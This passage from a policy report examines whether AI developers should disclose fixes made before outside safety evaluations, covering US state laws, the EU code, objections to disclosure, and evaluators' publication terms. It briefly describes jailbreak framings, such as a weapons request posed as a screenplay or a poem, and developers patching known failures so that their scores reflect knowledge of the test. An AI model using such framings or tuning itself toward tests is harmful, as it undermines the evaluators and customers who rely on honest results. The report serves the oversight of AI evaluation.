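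SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither requirement would make a developer disclose a fix made before a test. A known jailbreak that staff patch before anyone misuses it is unlikely to count as a critical incident.

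The yearly audits required by the Illinois law, the first in any state, begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit requirement doesn't by itself require a developer to disclose its fixes, but if the developer's published framework promised to log fixes made before outside tests, an auditor checking compliance with the framework could ask to see the log. The audit might then confirm that the log was complete, even if the public never saw it.

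### Objections to disclosure

#### Helping attackers

A list of repaired weaknesses could show attackers where to look. If a developer announces that it has trained its model to refuse weapons requests framed as screenplays, an attacker may try poems. The announcement does little harm if the fix also covers poems, but otherwise it points attackers to a weakness that still exists. Disclosure is therefore most dangerous for narrow fixes, which are the ones readers most need to know about.

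Developers can reduce the danger by giving the evaluator the full list of fixes and publishing only the failure rates before and after them, along with a broad category such as "biological misuse". The published information would be enough to show that A's rank depended on its fix, but would contain no instructions for an attack. Bowen and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for dangerous capabilities, in which developers give details to government institutes, which then write public summaries. SecureBio already withholds hazardous material from its reports and states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

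#### Punishing developers who search hardest

A developer that looks hard for failures will have more fixes to disclose than one that doesn't. In the audit, DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1, so a reader who counted admitted problems might have preferred R1 to OpenAI's o1. Developers that expected readers to compare models this way would have a reason to search less, or to keep no record of what they found.

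If developers are ranked on unfamiliar test items, they gain nothing from disclosing a short list of fixes. Suppose developer A discloses 30 fixes and fails 6% of the unfamiliar items, while developer B discloses none and fails 12%. A should rank first, and its list of fixes shows only that it worked to improve its score. Developers could also report how hard they searched for problems, so that readers can tell whether a developer that lists no fixes found no problems or didn't look.

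Disclosure also has to apply to every developer being compared. If only A publishes its "before" score, readers will discount A's result and accept those of rivals that may have made just as many fixes. Developers therefore have little reason to disclose their fixes unless customers, evaluators or a regulator ask all of them the same questions.

#### Models that change every day

Developers train models continuously and may adjust their filters several times a week, so a complete list of changes would be so long that hardly anyone would read it. Some changes also have no clear "before" version. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, in which case a version without safeguards never existed and the developer has to build one for the test. That takes work and creates a dangerous model that somebody might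 steal.

A developer could save one snapshot of its model when it first learns of a test and another when the test begins, then run both on the same items. Instead of listing every change, it would name only the datasets and filters it had added to remove known failures. The older snapshot would have known weaknesses but would usually keep most of its safeguards, so storing it should be less risky than building a model with no safeguards.

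If a disclosure rule covered only the last month before a test, a developer could make its fixes five weeks ahead and disclose nothing. For a test that an evaluator repeats every year, it would be better for the rule to cover all fixes since the previous public release, because the developer already knew the evaluator's methods by then.

The EU code sets a threshold for reporting changes made after release, so minor updates can be left out. Signatories must revise their report when they have reason to think a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. They must generally also revise the reports on their most capable models every six months. Each revision includes a log of how and why the report changed. A similar threshold could separate a major repair from a small adjustment to a filter, though the developer would usually decide which was which.

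#### Whether one good argument is enough

Some people see a safety test as support for a single argument that a model is safe, either because it lacks dangerous abilities or because its safeguards hold. On this view, a developer can stop testing once it has shown one of these, and earlier fixes don't matter as long as the final model passes.

Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also inform plans for later models and for cases where safeguards fail. The objection is more persuasive for a decision about one release than for a comparison, because a customer choosing between A and B needs to know how much their scores reflect knowledge of the test.

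### What evaluators are free to publish

An evaluator that learns about a fix may be unable to tell readers, because developers that let outsiders test an unreleased model often limit what those outsiders may publish. The table gives the terms that the Future of Life Institute recorded in November 2025, partly from the companies' survey answers.

| Developer | Evaluators' freedom to publish |
|---|---|
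| Anthropic | After company review, with possible redactions |
| OpenAI | No approval needed for independent tests of released models, but required for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind | Company staff write the reports and don't name the evaluators |
| xAI | After company review, with possible redactions |
| Z.ai | No approval needed once the model is public |

OpenAI's terms restrict publication by the evaluators who are most likely to know about fixes. An evaluator who tested several snapshots before release could measure the effect of a fix but needs OpenAI's approval to report it. OpenAI also has the final say over which of the evaluator's findings appear in its system card. Someone who tests the released model through an ordinary account can publish without permission but has no earlier snapshot to compare it with.

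SecureBio keeps more control over what is published. It doesn't let developers redact results to hide poor performance, and where publication is appropriate it issues its own report beside the company's, so that readers don't have to rely on excerpts. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so publicly. But developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, and a developer could plausibly claim that a list of its training changes qualifies.

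The EU code partly protects evaluators' independence. Signatories that pass external evaluators' reports to the AI Office must do so in a way that lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings" but also respects existing confidentiality obligations. An evaluator that has already signed a strict non-disclosure agreement may therefore gain little.

Before agreeing to a test, an evaluator could negotiate the right to publish, next to each score, whether the developer disclosed its pre-test fixes, reported that it made none, or declined to answer. The details of the fixes could stay confidential. A developer could refuse access over this condition, and refusing would be easier if other evaluators didn't require it.
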